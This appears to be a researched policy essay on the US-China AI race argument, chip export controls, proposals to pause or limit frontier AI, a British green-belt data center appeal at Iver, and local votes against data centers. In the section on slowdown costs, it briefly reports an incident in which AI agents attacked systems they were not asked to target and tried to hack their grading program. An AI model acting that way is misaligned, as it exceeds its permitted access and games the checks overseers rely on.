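Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the Cambridge researchers who warned about race rhetoric in 2018, now argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China's public statements don't suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that much of the lobbying comes from tech companies, which know more than the public does and have an interest in exaggerating foreign threats.

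His claim is narrower than his title. He disputes that China is racing for a permanent advantage, but he doesn't deny that it competes in AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he also calls it "plausible" that a leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent.

People who disagree with him can reply that a secret Chinese program wouldn't show up in public statements, but neither would a program that didn't exist. Chinese companies provide better evidence against him. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), his company's main objective. A speaker on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that China is running several races of its own, one of which is to keep pace with American models.

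China could also overtake America without racing. If ordinary commercial ambition keeps its companies some months behind the best American models, they will reach dangerous capabilities some months later, and a long American pause would let them pull ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good reason to think Beijing might accept a deal, but a weaker reason to think America can safely stop alone. Rendall and colleagues also worry that the story of a race could be self-fulfilling, because China may feel it has to race if it believes America is racing for dominance.

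### Would a lead be decisive?

The case that a lead is decisive has become stronger since Abiri questioned it in August 2025. That case depends on AI taking over AI research, which would make a small lead compound. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in such conditions "a lead of mere months could be decisive." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now thinks those conditions are beginning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

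Anthropic had already made the geopolitical case in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, arguing that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, objected to two of the paper's assumptions. The first was its timeline, because people have been predicting since at least 2017 that AGI is two years away. This objection looks weaker now that AI companies use AI models to build their successors. The second was that powerful AI would change the military balance almost immediately. This objection still has merit, because an army has to build, test and learn to use any weapon a model designs.

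Experts also disagree about what even a superintelligence could do. Some strategists fear that it could find and destroy a rival's submarines and missile launchers. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such an attack. The advantage might also be short-lived, because spies could steal the winning model.

The evidence that a lead in AI could be decisive also supports slowing down. If AI systems are starting to do AI research on their own, a lead of a few months matters more, but people also have less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Amodei gives this acceleration as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

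### How far behind China is

China trails the United States by much more in computing capacity than in the quality of its models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2, the Memphis data center that runs on the disputed turbines in Southaven. Epoch AI found that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

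This compares only two sites, and a count of data centers in China would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them, though he has a political interest in saying so. But TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. This is progress, but it doesn't mean China has caught up, because answering users requires less of a chip than training a new frontier model does.

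Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies were "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

America has the chips and says it needs more power plants to run them, while China has the power and needs chips. This helps the race argument for new power plants, because America can't use its main advantage without electricity. It also means that selling chips to China could matter more than building or blocking almost any single data center.

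### Selling chips to China

The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those limits. It reversed itself three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and has since allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under some conditions.

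Critics find chip sales to China hard to reconcile with the race argument. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that the company's chief executive compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, objected that the government couldn't claim to be winning while "handing your competitor the tools to catch up." The same objection applies to an official who tells a county that the country can't risk a few months' delay.

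The government has given several answers. When H20 sales resumed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. If they did, Huawei would lose customers and Washington would keep some leverage. Bessent has instead emphasized the limits, calling the H200 a second-tier chip and the best China can buy under license. He adds that there has been "a paucity of orders" as Chinese companies build their own systems.

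Few orders would mean that the sales help China less than the critics fear, but also that the plan to make Chinese developers dependent isn't working. Bessent's evidence therefore weakens Lutnick's defense.

In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or company secrets. Days later the Commerce Department restricted the rental of American computing power through other countries. Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their users. Exporters also face extra licensing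 requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the department's policy as promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate business while keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security. The aim is coherent, but officials still have to decide which chips are too sensitive to sell, and they have changed their minds about that more than once.

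Commentators drew very different lessons. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, concluded that it was "time for America to accelerate." If chips are leaking to China, though, the obvious remedy is to stop the leak, and building faster at home doesn't do that. The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) contrasted AI leaders' talk of an existential threat from China with Nvidia's help in keeping China in the race. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, made the opposite criticism, that politicians say "national security" when they mean protecting America's economic dominance. Huang was back in charge after eleven days, and by then the urgency about beating China "went quiet," as O'Byrne (2026) put it in *But China?*

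This suggests that officials don't always believe a few months will decide everything. It doesn't refute the race argument, since a government can be right about the race even if it is wrong about chips.

### What a slowdown would cost

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because of the acceleration and partly because of an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to target and tried to hack the program grading them. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

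He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

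Amodei went further on November 30, when his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and its own security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other work, including alignment.

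Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." So he accepts the race argument against stopping but not against slowing down. His position also depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

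Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it achieves very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the postponement. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

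Amodei's essay also suggested a measure that would have a larger effect, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. The first two columns of numbers below are the group's median estimates, which it considers very uncertain. The last column subtracts the longer delay from a six-month American lead, the low end of Amodei's range, assuming that every leading American company waits and no Chinese company does.

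| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | What remains of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 5 months |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 1 to 2.5 months |

The claim that slowing down gives away America's lead is therefore wrong about Anthropic's delay. Even if the delay set the whole country back three days, America would lose less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. The claim is closer to right about the longer waiting period, which would use up most of such a lead, and it is right about a pause of several years that only America observes.

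Lifland accepts this last point. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. But he concludes that America needs a deal with China, and should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show it is serious. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, America would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. The danger is that China could use the pause to catch up while it negotiated.

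### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

People who fear a Chinese lead have good reasons. China is a one-party state with extensive surveillance, and superintelligence might make that kind of rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States. In a related objection to Amodei, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the powers he expects from AI, such as swarms of armed drones and total surveillance, and questions whether anyone should help the United States get them first.

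Weighing the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of a Chinese lead depends on odds that people who make the reply rarely state. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down cuts the chance of humans losing control of AI from 10 percent to 6 percent but raises the chance that China leads from 10 percent to 25 percent. The first risk falls by 4 percentage points and the second rises by 15, so slowing down is worth doing if losing control would be at least 3.75 times as bad as a Chinese lead.

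Someone who thinks that losing control of AI means human extinction would probably accept a Chinese lead in order to slow development, but someone who thinks engineers would catch and fix a misbehaving system would not. People who expect that nobody could control such a system see a Chinese lead as hardly worse than an American one.

Officials may not weigh the risks of AI calmly. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." The three warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

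### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

Some people agree that America must lead but conclude that it should eventually slow down. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. With a year's lead, for instance, it could spend six months on alignment and still finish first. Without a lead, it would have to choose between safety and winning.

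This view explains why Anthropic supports strict chip controls as well as a slower pace, since controls could lengthen the lead that a slowdown uses up. It also explains part of the six-week delay, which Anthropic wants partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A spy who copied them could wipe out much of the American lead overnight.

The weakness of planning to use America's lead for safety is that somebody has to decide when to do it. Officials can say that a short lead is too short to give up, and companies can say that there is no hurry if the lead is long. Trump's July 2025 order on data centers aims to extend the lead but doesn't specify how much would be enough. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that his administration would use the lead for safety, and they fault Aschenbrenner for assuming that China wouldn't attack before America reached superintelligence.

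A single company has even less of a lead to give up than the country does, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waited long enough to make a difference, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it well before any Chinese company did. This is why Amodei wants companies to agree on limits, although he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

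### The proposals to stop AI and to limit it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Vance Ginn objects that blocking data centers gives China an advantage, and he is probably right about a nationwide halt. The bill would leave existing data centers running, so America wouldn't lose its computing lead at once, but China could keep building.

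The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar safeguards. This partly answers the objection, but China is ordering few American chips, so the ban would probably slow China much less than the halt would slow America. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. The suit invokes California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An order against these five American developers wouldn't bind DeepSeek. That is a reason for a judge to hesitate before granting so broad a remedy,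 but it doesn't affect whether the companies broke California law.

On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Fifteen months earlier, Brockman had been one of the main backers of the political committee that said state AI laws would let China win.

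They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay under the limit and still improve its model through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. He still offered to work with OpenAI.

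The reply that China would win still applies to limits that only American companies accept. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, their developers could reach an American limit within about a year. The American companies would have until then to show that their safeguards work or to persuade Chinese companies to accept the same limit. A shared limit would require a shared test and some way to check the results, and the governments' dialogue on testing methods is one place to start.

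## A British comparison: the data center at Iver, Buckinghamshire

Britain is well behind the United States and China in AI, so nobody can plausibly argue that one more British data center will decide which country leads. Developers there can make the more modest argument that Britain will lose investment to its neighbors. The developers of a proposed data center near Iver, a village just west of London, argued this in December 2024, after the local council had refused them permission. A minister approved the project in July 2025. His decision letter and the report of the inspector who had heard the case (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2025) show that he gave no separate weight to the loss of business to other countries. Six months after the approval, the government admitted that it was flawed for an unrelated reason.

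### How a minister can overrule a council

In England a developer applies to the local council for planning permission. If the council refuses, the developer can appeal, and a government planning inspector usually decides. But the housing secretary can "recover" the appeal, and then a minister decides after the inspector holds a public inquiry and makes a recommendation. Ministers can also "call in" an application before the council has ruled on it. Either way, the council can't veto the minister's decision and can only challenge its legality in the High Court.

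A British minister can approve a data center over a local refusal. American officials have that power mainly on federal land, as at Boulder City. In Utah, the state agency needed Box Elder County's consent, and West Virginia's lawmakers had to pass a statute to take power from their counties. Someone making the race argument in Britain therefore needs to persuade only the minister, who must give written reasons that a court can review.

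Under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008, ministers can also bypass the council by directing that the national government will decide on a large project from the start. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government issued one such direction, *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026), on December 4. In September, Central Bedfordshire Council lost the final say over a £9.5 billion data center, according to Hutchinson's *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council* (2026).

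### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025, the month after the Iver inquiry, the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. He wanted Britain to develop its own AI instead of only buying it from abroad. He also proposed AI growth zones, areas where data centers would get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. Prime Minister Keir Starmer spoke of winning a global race when he launched the plan.

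None of this appears in the Iver decision. The minister listed the policies he had taken into account, and the plan isn't among them, although it came out almost six months before he decided. He didn't treat the site as part of a growth zone, and he never mentioned AI in his letter.

### The site and the council's refusal

The site is a former landfill of about 55 acres beside the M25, the motorway that circles London. It is in the green belt, a ring of land around the city where planning policy prevents most new building to stop sprawl. According to the law firm CMS, an earlier housing secretary rejected a plan for three data center buildings there in October 2023, mainly because it would harm the green belt and the character of the area. In March 2024 the developers, Greystoke Land and Altrad UK, proposed two buildings instead, with less than half the floor space and a height of 14 meters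 rather than 23, not counting the flues. The data center would use 90 megawatts.

Buckinghamshire Council refused permission in June 2024. It objected that the buildings would push the edge of London across the River Colne into open countryside. It had also objected to the effects on air quality and wildlife, but dropped both objections after reaching an agreement with the developers, who promised about £5 million for air quality if they installed diesel backup generators.

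Residents worried about exhaust, noise, traffic and asbestos buried in the landfill. The minister's permission came with 49 conditions, including an asbestos plan, noise limits and proof that the generators would be as clean as promised. Residents might reasonably have doubted that the council would enforce all of these, but they got more specific answers than the people of Box Elder County did before their commissioners voted.

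### Losing business to Frankfurt

At the inquiry, the developers named Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin as London's competitors. They said London had 42 percent of the European data center market but could easily lose its position. Amsterdam had paused new data centers and fallen behind Frankfurt, which in 2023 added more capacity than London for the first time. If the minister refused permission, they argued, a £1 billion investment could go to one of these cities.

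In a joint statement with the developers, the council had already agreed that without data centers Britain might lose investment to continental Europe. But it objected to counting that loss as a further reason for approval. The need for the data center and its economic benefits already had weight, it argued, so giving weight to their loss would count them twice. The developers replied that "to see that benefit go to a direct competitor is something else entirely." The inspector, George Baird, agreed with the developers and gave the consequences of refusal significant weight.

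The council had the better argument. If a data center goes to Frankfurt, Britain loses the jobs and investment, but Germany's gain does Britain little further harm. Nobody at the inquiry suggested that German data centers were a threat to Britain. The council's reply would be weaker against the American version of the race argument, because someone who thinks AI could decide a military contest with China sees China's gain as a harm in itself, on top of what America loses.

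The developers' arguments were also in tension with each other. They said the data center had to be in the Slough Availability Zone, a cluster of data centers that must stay close together to provide fast and reliable cloud services, and that even London's other clusters couldn't meet Slough's needs. If so, Frankfurt couldn't either. Even if the investor took its money to Germany, customers would still need capacity near Slough, and another investor would have a good reason to build it.

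One objector, S. Kavanagh, supported the growth of the data center industry but opposed building on this site. He pointed out that large sites for training AI don't need to be in a central location. The need at Iver was mostly for cloud computing, so leading in AI would have been a poor reason to choose that site.

### What the minister counted

Matthew Pennycook, the housing and planning minister, made the decision on behalf of Angela Rayner, then the housing secretary. Most news reports attribute it to her. British planning decisions give each argument a weight. The weights in this case, from heaviest to lightest, were "substantial," "significant," "moderate" and "limited."

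| Reason to approve | Council | Inspector | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | Significant | Substantial | Substantial |
| Need for data centers around Slough | Significant | Substantial | Significant |
| Lack of other sites | Significant | Substantial | Significant |
| Investment and economic growth | Significant | Substantial | Significant |
| Benefits to health care and other services | Limited | Significant | No separate weight |
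| Consequences of refusal, including losses to rival countries | None | Significant | No separate weight |

Pennycook justified the last entry essentially as the council had, saying he had already given weight to the need and the economic benefits. He did not name any rival country.

He relied heavily on need, but he measured it for the Slough cluster rather than the whole country. The cluster was expected to need about 2,486 megawatts of new capacity between 2024 and 2029, and Iver would supply less than 4 percent of that. The council and the developers had agreed that the need was of national importance, and Baird gave it extra weight because the government had classified data centers as critical national infrastructure. That classification was the closest thing in the case to a national security argument, and Pennycook didn't mention it.

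Pennycook also gave significant weight to economic benefit in the body of the letter, but he left it out, probably by oversight, when he listed the reasons for approval at the end. He gave the heaviest weight only to jobs. The developers expected about 230 at the site and 500 more across London and the South East.

Competition may still have influenced the policy Pennycook was applying. The council noted at the inquiry that national planning policy mentions areas where Britain can be a global leader in innovation. Pennycook instead cited the policy's support for economic growth. The developers and the inspector both used rivalry as a reason, but the minister did not, and by his own account it added nothing to the case for approval.

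### The change in green belt policy

A new planning policy probably helped the developers more than their arguments about Frankfurt. On December 12, 2024, the day after the inquiry opened, the government introduced a category called "grey belt" for green belt land that does little to stop cities from sprawling, keep towns apart or protect the setting of historic towns. Developers can build on it if there is an unmet need and the project passes a few other tests. On the rest of the green belt, they have to show "very special circumstances," meaning that the benefits clearly outweigh the harm.

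Baird thought the site was too important in containing London to count as grey belt. He recommended approval anyway, because he found that the benefits, including keeping business from going to rival countries, clearly outweighed the harm. Pennycook decided that the site was grey belt, since the motorway, the river and existing development would contain any building there. He could therefore give no weight to the harm to the green belt and weigh the benefits only against the damage to the landscape and views.

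The council had argued that protecting the green belt should outweigh the project's benefits, even if every benefit got the weight the developers wanted. Pennycook's reclassification removed the council's strongest objection, so he did not have to say that beating Frankfurt mattered more than open countryside. His ministry was applying a new policy that it had written itself, a power that no American official in the earlier cases had to the same degree.

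Francis Taylor Building's *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State* (2025) shows that the Iver data center was one of several hyperscale projects approved in the green belt. Another of them, at Court Lane, is also in Iver. Jones Day (2025), another law firm, expected the trend in favor of large data centers to continue.

### The legal challenge

The campaign group Foxglove, which challenges the power of technology companies, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan had warned at the inquiry that the developers' green promises weren't binding. For instance, the developers said they understood that the future operator would sign an industry pact on renewable energy, but they couldn't force it to. They also promised enough renewable energy to cover the buildings' "administrative function," but didn't say whether that included the servers. The groups asked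 the government either to make such promises enforceable or to give them no weight.

Pennycook gave moderate weight to the project's contribution to fighting climate change. He required at least 10 percent of its "regulated" energy to come from local renewable or low-carbon sources. But in British building rules, regulated energy covers uses such as heating and lighting, so the condition left out most of the electricity the data center would use.

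He also agreed that the project didn't need an environmental impact assessment, a detailed study that British law requires for developments likely to have significant environmental effects. The groups challenged the approval in August 2025, arguing that the government had ignored the data center's huge demand for electricity and water and hadn't properly considered its effect on the climate (Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025)).

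On January 19, 2026, three days before a High Court hearing, the government wrote to the groups to say that it had made a "serious logical error" and that the court should quash the permission. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the government had ruled out an assessment by relying on measures to reduce the environmental effects, although the developers were not legally required to carry them out. Global Action Plan describes a similar failure to hold the developer and the future operator to their commitments. Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026), from the groups' lawyers, goes further and reports that the government admitted it was wrong to rule that no assessment was needed.

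On any of these accounts, the government didn't concede that Britain has less need for data centers or that protecting the green belt should have prevailed. Gowling WLG called the concession "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn." The government couldn't defend the approval by citing Britain's need for investment, because that need had no bearing on whether the promised measures were binding.

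### What has happened since

Greystoke, the developer, continued to contest the case after the government conceded, and the judge allowed the groups' case to proceed on all grounds. In April 2026 Greystoke accepted that it would have to make its environmental measures binding through a contract with the council, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026). Foxglove didn't say whether the court had formally quashed the permission or whether a minister would have to decide again.

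Before Greystoke's concession, Gowling WLG expected the court to quash the permission and the government then to refuse the project, which could have delayed the developer by two years or more. The campaigners now seem to expect the data center to go ahead. Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan welcomed the renewable energy commitments but said local people were "still having to tolerate being neighbours with Big Tech." The contract addresses the groups' complaint about unenforceable promises, but not the council's complaint that the buildings don't belong in the countryside.

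Pennycook could have required such a contract in July 2025, since the groups had asked for enforceable promises seven months earlier. Doing so would probably have spared the developer most of the next nine months of legal trouble.

Buckinghamshire Council did not oppose data centers in general. In October 2026 it approved one for Amazon near the M25, with 27 backup generators and a £600,000 payment to offset air pollution (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon gets green light to build huge tech hub near M25*). The council concluded that the need for data centers outweighed other considerations, so no minister had to overrule it.

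## Councils, ballots and governors that refused

Unlike a refusal by Buckinghamshire Council, an American city's refusal to rezone private land for a data center is usually final, unless a legislature has taken away the city's power or the developer wins in court. Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb of nearly 300,000 people, refused a data center in December 2025, after a former US senator warned that the federal government would soon take the decision away from the city. Over the next year, voters in dozens of towns also rejected data centers.

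### Sinema's warning to Chandler

Active Infrastructure, a New York developer, wanted to replace an empty office building on Chandler's Price Road with an AI data center of 422,877 square feet and five smaller buildings for technology companies. It estimated the investment at $2.5 billion. Chandler already had ten data centers. Under rules it adopted in 2022, a new one can't be the main use of a site unless the council specifically approves it, so the developer needed the council to rezone the land.

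Kyrsten Sinema, who represented Arizona in the Senate until January 2025, spoke for the project at two public meetings that October. She advises the law firm Hogan Lovells and co-chairs the AI Infrastructure Coalition. *Arizona city rejects data center after AI lobbying push* (Plautz, 2025) lists Microsoft, Meta and the owner of Arizona's largest utility among the coalition's backers.

On October 15 she told the planning commission that Chandler could still decide how and when data centers were built. "When federal preemption comes, we'll no longer have that privilege," she said, according to Deseret News (2025). Common Dreams reports that she based this on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On October 16 she told the council that her coalition was working to make American AI "globally dominant," according to the City of Chandler's *City Council Regular Meeting Minutes* (2025). The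 minutes don't record her mentioning China, but she had said on CNN in September that the Action Plan set a path "to win the AI race against China."

Sinema argued that Chandler would get data centers anyway, and on worse terms if it waited. She wasn't asking the city to put up with noise for the good of the country. The prospect of worse terms later can be a good reason to approve a project. Nine months later, officials in Boulder City were complaining that a federal approval had taken away their chance to say yes and collect the rent.

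But the Boulder City site was federal land. The Chandler site was private, so the federal government would probably have needed a new law to override the city's zoning. Trump's executive order on AI laws, signed on the day of Chandler's vote, proposed leaving state rules on data centers alone.

### What the developer promised

The planning commission voted 5 to 1 for the project, against the advice of the city's planners. By the time it reached the council, the developer had accepted conditions on most of the usual complaints. The City of Chandler's *City Council Regular Meeting Minutes* (2025) for December 11 describe them:

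- **Water:** The cooling system would recirculate its water, and the data center would have a one-inch meter, which can deliver only about 50,000 gallons a day.
- **Electricity:** The developer would pay for the new power equipment, at a cost its lawyer put at $242 million. It would also owe a minimum charge if it used less power than expected.
- **Noise:** The data center could not be louder than the existing background noise, and outside experts would check every year for five years.
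- **Jobs:** The smaller buildings would have at least two full-time jobs per 1,000 square feet, or the developer would pay $2,000 a year for each missing job.
- **Taxes:** The developer would make up any city revenue lost to later state or federal tax breaks.

Several residents said the data center would use about 50,000 gallons of water a day. That was roughly the city's limit. Jeffrey Zygler, the developer's chief executive, expected it to use 3,000 to 5,000. The old cooling system in the empty building was using about a million gallons a month. The data center would have used less than a sixth of that by Zygler's estimate, and about one and a half times as much at the city's limit.

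The city could have enforced the developer's promises as a contract.

### What residents said

The city had received 256 messages against the data center and 10 in favor by the afternoon of the vote, according to *Thumbs down*, an openly hostile account in the local weekly Phoenix New Times. More than three dozen people spoke against the data center that evening. The minutes record four clear supporters, two of whom spoke for construction unions or their members.

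Opponents talked about water, noise, air pollution and electricity bills. One said that the local utility, SRP, had raised its rates by 24 percent since 2021. Others disliked AI itself and expected it to put people out of work.

Jeff Weninger, a resident, pointed to a nearby site that the city had approved in 2010, whose backers promised 8,000 to 10,000 jobs. He said it now had eight data centers, about 400 jobs, and neighbors who had made hundreds of noise complaints. Active Infrastructure responded by citing the penalty for missing jobs, which at $2,000 a year is far less than a salary. Another speaker pointed out that small penalties give a company little reason to hire anyone.

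Joseph Russo also worried about the federal government, but drew the opposite conclusion from Sinema's. He said a recent executive order on state oversight of AI might make the data center harder for the city to regulate once it was built. The order exempts data center rules, so he may have misjudged it, but his reasoning was sound, because a city that expects to lose its power over data centers has a reason not to let in another one.

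Vean Simon III came closest to the race argument that evening when he said that AI is a global industry and that cities have to invest in it to remain competitive. He was worried that Chandler, rather than the United States, would fall behind.

### Why the council said no

The council rejected the project 7 to 0. The minutes summarize what each member said before the vote.

| Member | Reason |
|---|---|
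| OD Harris | It didn't fit the general plan that voters had approved, which reserves the Price Road area for research and high-quality jobs |
| Matt Orlando | It had no guaranteed customers, and he didn't understand how investors would get their money back |
| Christine Ellis, vice mayor | She had asked what the city would gain, and she listened to residents |
| Angel Encinas | He weighed the long-term benefits and wanted projects that were the right fit |
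| Jane Poston | She considered what was best for Chandler and what residents had told her |
| Kevin Hartke, mayor | The site was wrong for a data center under the general plan |
| Jennifer Hawkins | None recorded |

Nobody in the table mentions China or preemption, but the minutes are a summary and may leave remarks out. Plautz reports that Ellis said she had long judged the project by its local benefits, not by the national push to build AI, and that she had asked Sinema, "what's in it for Chandler?"

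Supporters of the race argument can fairly object that if every council counts only its own benefits, none may accept a project that would help the whole country. That is the best reason for letting a higher level of government decide some of these cases. But it doesn't show that a council elected by Chandler's residents should have given their interests less weight, or that this particular data center mattered to the country.

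Orlando's questions suggest that the data center didn't matter much to the race with China, at least not soon. City staff expected the utility to deliver the main power supply around 2031 or 2032. Zygler said the site could start on a smaller line and might get full power earlier if other projects fell through. Still, a data center that might wait six years for its main power supply is of little use when people worry about losing a lead of a few months.

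Orlando, though, was thinking about the project's economics, not China. He had just been to Wall Street, where analysts had told him about a possible AI bubble. "I don't care about the water. We'll fix that," he said, according to Phoenix New Times. He wanted a convincing business case but didn't get one. The data center itself would have employed only 50 to 80 people.

Sinema may have hurt her own side. The public seats were mostly empty when she spoke in October and full in December. Several people told Phoenix New Times that they had first heard of the project when they saw video of her. One of them, Alexandria Jones, said Sinema "was basically threatening us." The developer's lawyer instead attributed the turnout to mass mailings that somebody had sent well beyond the neighborhood after the planning commission's meeting. The video and the mailings probably both helped fill the room.

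On the day of the vote, Sinema told Fox News that people "kind of on the left" were spreading misinformation about data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders congratulated Chandler afterward. But pro-business moderates control the council, as Axios' *Chandler's data center vote triggers national progressive praise* (2025) reports, and they explained their vote mostly in terms of jobs, customers and land use.

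### The ballots of 2026

The first prominent votes came in April. In Festus, Missouri, voters unseated council members after the council approved a large data center. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a large data center was already under way, voters passed a referendum that gave them a say over big tax incentives for developers.

On June 2 voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86 to 14 percent. The ban stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) in CP&DR, a publication on California planning.

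November 3 was by far the biggest day, with 41 local measures on the ballot in ten states. Voters went against data centers in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election reference site Ballotpedia. The 40 included 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, 22 of which are in the table.

| Type of measure | Number | Where |
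|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium on building | 3 | Maine |
| Statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |

Other measures set zoning rules or required a public vote on any project that would use more than a certain amount of land, electricity or water. In some places, voters rejected proposals that would have helped developers. Boulder City voters, for example, refused to open city land to data centers.

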